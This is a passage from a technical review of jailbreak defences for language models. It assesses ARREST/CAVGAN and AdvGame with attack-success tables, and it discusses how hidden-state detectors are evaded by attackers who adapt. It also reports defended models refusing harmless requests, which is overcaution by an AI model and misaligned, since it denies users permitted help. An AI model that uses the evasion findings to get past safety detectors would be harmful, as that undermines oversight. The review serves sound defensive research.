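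The generator's output cancels out. Training moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the state from compliance toward refusal, in a direction that doesn't depend on the current state. This resembles adding the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, except that each request has its own direction.

The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, measured as the percentage of replies that contain none of more than 200 refusal phrases. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is an older method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along directions found by probes.

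| Model | Base | Chat version | Base with ITI | Base with ARREST | Base with contrastive ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.04 | 0.19 | 58.84 | 49.80 | 45.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.84 | 12.30 | 31.15 | 30.69 | 27.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.19 | 0.76 | 4.81 | 5.58 | 7.69 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 78.27 | 28.07 | 63.08 | 50.57 | 49.61 |

Across these models and four sets of harmful requests, contrastive ARREST lowered the base model's attack success rate in all 16 cases. The ordinary chat version's rate was even lower in 15 of them, and ITI, a simpler method, beat contrastive ARREST in five, including all four on Qwen. ARREST needs the chat model for training, so anyone able to train it already has the chat model and would usually be safer using that directly.

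Dasgupta and colleagues respond that matching refusal phrases misses "soft" refusals, in which a model explains why a request is dangerous instead of apologizing. They have a point, because the two measures conflict on AdvBench with Llama-2-7B. GPT-4.1-nano rated 80.38% of contrastive ARREST's replies as soft refusals, while phrase matching counted 45.96% as successful attacks, so at least 26% of the replies fell into both groups. But GPT-4.1-nano also found soft refusals in 75% of the replies from the unmodified Llama-3.1 base model, which suggests either that the judge was lenient or that the base model already refused softly most of the time. Neither measure directly tests whether a reply contains harmful information.

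A larger gap is the lack of tests on harmless requests. The published procedure does not switch the generator off for these requests, so the model might refuse them too.

In one ablation, correcting several layers was not meaningfully better than correcting one. In another, Dasgupta and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-1}$ and found that attack success rose once $\lambda$ exceeded $10^{-7}$. They explain that a large $\lambda$ makes the generator preserve too much of the original content, but the reconstruction loss measures distance from the chat model's state, not from the original one. Elsewhere, they argue that a very large $\lambda$ would force the generator to copy the chat model's refusal, which should lower attack success.

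The defence got worse as the adversarial term lost relative weight, possibly because squared error favors averages. If similar base states have different targets, the reconstruction loss is lowest at an average of those targets, which may not make the model refuse. The decline is weak evidence that the discriminator contributes something, but there is no run without the adversarial term to confirm it.

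Dasgupta and colleagues also tested transfer by training contrastive ARREST on one set of harmful requests and testing it on another. In 11 of 12 such pairings, the attack success rate was lower than when the training and test requests came from the same set. For example, the rate on TrustLLM requests was 18.91% after training on AdvBench, but 37.39% after training on TrustLLM itself. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness. But the result is hard to explain, because learned methods normally do worse on unfamiliar data, and the two kinds of test may have differed in some other way.

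Their plots also show that the generated states are less spread out than those of either the base or the chat model. They interpret this as greater reliability, but mode collapse would also reduce the spread.

### Attackers who adapt

The SafeEdit templates are fixed, so CAVGAN's results don't show how well its defence would hold up against an attacker who knows about the discriminator. Liu and colleagues say that white-box attackers who shape hidden states to avoid detection remain an open challenge. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found another hidden-state detector weak against attackers who optimize against it. CAVGAN's discriminator does train against a generator that adapts, but the generator only changes hidden states, and the discriminator stops learning when training ends.

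*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method from December 2025 in which the attacker and the defender are separate language models. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender replies, and a third model compares pairs of replies and picks the better one. Both the attacker and the defender learn from these preferences. AdvGame therefore retrains the defended model rather than leaving it unchanged and adding a detector.

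Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one refused. The two players' goals are not exact opposites, because an attacker rewarded for any bad reply could win by making the defender write gibberish. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it. CAVGAN's generator has no such restriction, so it could fool the discriminator by erasing the request from the hidden state.

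The defender improved greatly on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models CAVGAN also used. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate of ready-made jailbreaks from HarmBench fell from 31.6% to 4.7%. The defender also held up fairly well when attackers optimized against it. On HarmBench requests, the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG's rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, a weaker result that Paulus and colleagues expected because they trained only against readable text.

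On harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the defence reduced the share that Qwen answered from 100% to 94.4%, and the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, the share barely changed for Qwen and rose for Llama.

Paulus and colleagues also ran the kind of control that CAVGAN lacks. They trained a defender against a fixed attacker, which had learned to format its rewrites correctly but not to make them more effective. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen, including rates for DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

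| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained against a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained against a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

In AdvGame, training against a fixed attacker achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Training against a learning attacker instead halved the remaining successful attacks on WildJailbreak. CAVGAN's generator may contribute more or less than AdvGame's learning attacker, because it works on hidden states and trains a detector instead of the model. Testing this would take little compute, since CAVGAN's discriminator is a small network trained on a few hundred hidden states, whereas AdvGame's runs took up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.
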